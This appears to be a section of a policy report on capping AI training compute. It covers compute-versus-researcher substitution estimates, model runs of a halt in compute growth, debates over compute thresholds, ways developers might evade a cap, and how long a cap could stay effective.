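Compute for experiments may matter as much as compute for the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of either as a possible bottleneck when AI helps to improve AI. But a limit on compute would do little to slow algorithmic progress if more researchers, or AI systems doing their work, could make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing them more carefully.

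Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. This measures how readily a company replaces one with the other when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, AI researchers could keep improving algorithms even with a fixed supply of compute. If it is below 1, the shortage of compute would eventually hold them back, however many there were.

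Whitfill and Wu's two methods produced opposite results. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used much more of it per employee, which implies an elasticity of 2.58. But leading models were also growing, so experiments close to their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that researchers could not replace experiments at all.

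The second answer supports a cap, but it is fragile. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Neither answer settles whether algorithms would keep improving without more compute.

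The second method also points to a weakness in capping only the largest runs. If leading models stopped growing but chip purchases continued, companies could run more experiments close to the maximum permitted size. Algorithms might then improve faster than before. A limit on the total stock of chips would avoid this problem.

### Halting compute growth in 2027 or 2029

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute for experiments and human labour both drive progress in algorithms. A member of the project ran the model with Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions to see what would happen if compute for training and experiments stopped growing. The milestone was an automated coder, an AI able to do all of a leading AI company's programming.

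| When compute stops growing | Automated coder | From then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| It does not stop | 2030 | About 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | More than 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

A halt in 2027 lengthens the wait for the automated coder from three years to 12. A halt two years later delays it by only about a year, because companies keep the chips they already have and have less progress left to make. Even the late halt makes the next step, from automated coder to superintelligence, take about three times as long, so someone who mainly fears that step would still have reason to want it.

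The result depends on several judgements about research. The project estimated from interviews and surveys that ten times as much compute for experiments produces about 2.5 times as much research progress, while a hundred times as much programming labour only doubles it. Compute for experiments is growing about threefold a year, so halting that growth removes roughly 70 per cent of the growth in research effort. The effect builds up slowly, so algorithms still improve at about half their normal speed over the first 12 years. The rest of the delay comes from training runs, which also stop growing.

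This run is not evidence that compute is essential to better algorithms, because the model assumes it. The run also used an unreleased version of the model and one forecaster's parameters, and it left out the possibility that AI would speed up research on chips. A sceptic in the same discussion thought that enough chips already existed for a dangerous AI, and guessed that ending all processor production would multiply the remaining time by only 1.3 to 3. For the 2027 halt, that would mean a delay of one to six years instead of nine.

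### Leaders, followers and thresholds

Efficiency also changes who can build a dangerous model. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of more efficient training. Through the access effect, more people can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. Through the performance effect, the companies with the most compute can use the same methods to reach a higher level, so they will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown want those companies to test for such capabilities and warn others, so that governments can prepare defences before the capabilities spread.

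A cap on computing power weakens the performance effect but not the access effect. The leaders can no longer get ahead by spending more on computing power, while followers keep getting closer to the maximum the cap allows. Fewer capabilities would arrive without warning, but the leaders' advantage would shrink, so less time would pass between the first dangerous model and the tenth.

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that training compute is a poor measure of risk. Small recent models often outperform much larger, older ones. Better data, further training and extra computing during use can all improve a model without adding much to its training compute. She expected fixed thresholds to fail and preferred thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of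 risk.

Supporters of thresholds accept much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not as the only basis for deciding what a developer must do. A company can estimate the compute before training starts, when the model cannot yet be tested. An imperfect filter is still useful if regulators update it and test the models it selects.

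That reply works for reporting rules, such as the thresholds already in law, but less well for a prohibition. If a reporting rule catches a harmless model, the developer does some paperwork, whereas a cap forbids the model. If a dangerous model falls just below the cap, the cap gives regulators no reason to examine it. Hooker's criticism is therefore strongest against a cap that governments adopt without other controls.

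### Ways round a cap

Developers who wanted to break a cap could spread a training run over many sites. Chips normally exchange results constantly during training, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train separately for many steps before sharing its results. In a 2023 experiment with a small model, researchers at Google DeepMind cut this traffic about 500-fold without making the model worse.

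At the same utilisation as before, a developer would need about 20 sites with 16 H100s each to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, or about 200 sites to reach 10²⁵. If slow connections wasted half the capacity, the number of sites would double. Each site would be too small for satellites to spot, but the organisers would have to buy $100 million worth of chips for the larger run and keep everyone involved quiet. Rules that count all the compute used for one model would make such a run illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it. In April 2026, MIRI published an analysis of how to catch covert runs of this kind.

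Consumer hardware is harder to control because so many people own it. Ordinary processors can be up to a thousand times less efficient than specialised AI chips, so replacing a large cluster with them would usually be impractical. But in 2019, researchers at Rice University trained one type of network 3.5 times faster on a 44-core processor than on an Nvidia AI chip, by calculating only the parts of the network that each input activated. Few developers adopted the method, which does not suit every kind of model. Gaming graphics cards are closer substitutes, but they have less memory and slower connections than data-centre chips.

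The third route, which is legal under most proposed caps, is to train a permitted model and then let it compute for longer on each question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the benefit of early reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute. A single gain of that size would let a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP match a conventional model trained with 10²⁶. The extra computing costs money on every question, which limits how widely people can use the model, but a criminal may need only one good answer. In one study, AI developed working attacks on software for about $24 each. Limits on the stock of chips would restrict this route, at least for large users, but a limit on training would not.

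### How long a cap might hold

How long a cap on computing power stays effective depends on how fast algorithms improve and how far the cap is below the amount that would be dangerous today. The table shows how long it would take before a permitted training run could match what now requires 10 or 100 times the cap.

| Assumption about algorithms | Gain per year | 10 times the cap | 100 times the cap |
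|---|---|---|---|
| Progress at a fixed small scale, as Patel and Han measured it | 1.57 times | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
| The 2024 estimate, slowed to half speed by a halt in compute growth | 1.7 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| The 2024 estimate | 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| The 2025 estimate | 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Catching up, lower figure | 16 times | 10 months | 1.7 years |
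| Catching up, higher figure | 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years |

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would hold for roughly two to four years at the middle rates if the dangerous capability now needed 10²⁷ FLOP. If the capability needed only 10²⁶, the cap might fail before governments had finished setting up inspections. AI systems that automate research could shorten these periods, though a shortage of experiments might offset some of their effect. The slower rates look more plausible if governments also limit the compute available for research, or manage to enforce the ban on algorithmic research that Scher and colleagues propose.

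Slower chip progress would make a forbidden training run more expensive, but it would not directly make a cap on computing power last longer, because the cap counts operations regardless of their price. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, the cost of reaching a given capability falls 3.9-fold each year and takes 3.4 years to fall by a factor of 100. Without chip progress, it would take 4.2 years, only about ten months longer. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, stopping chip progress adds four months.

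The indirect effect could be larger, since cheaper chips also let developers run more experiments. But most of the growth in compute for experiments comes from buying more chips. If that compute grows threefold a year while chips are improving, it would still grow 2.3-fold a year if they stopped. By the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, the research progress it produces would then grow by about 40 per cent a year instead of 55. Slowing the improvement of chips would therefore make a cap last modestly longer, whereas limiting chip production could make it last years longer if governments acted early enough.
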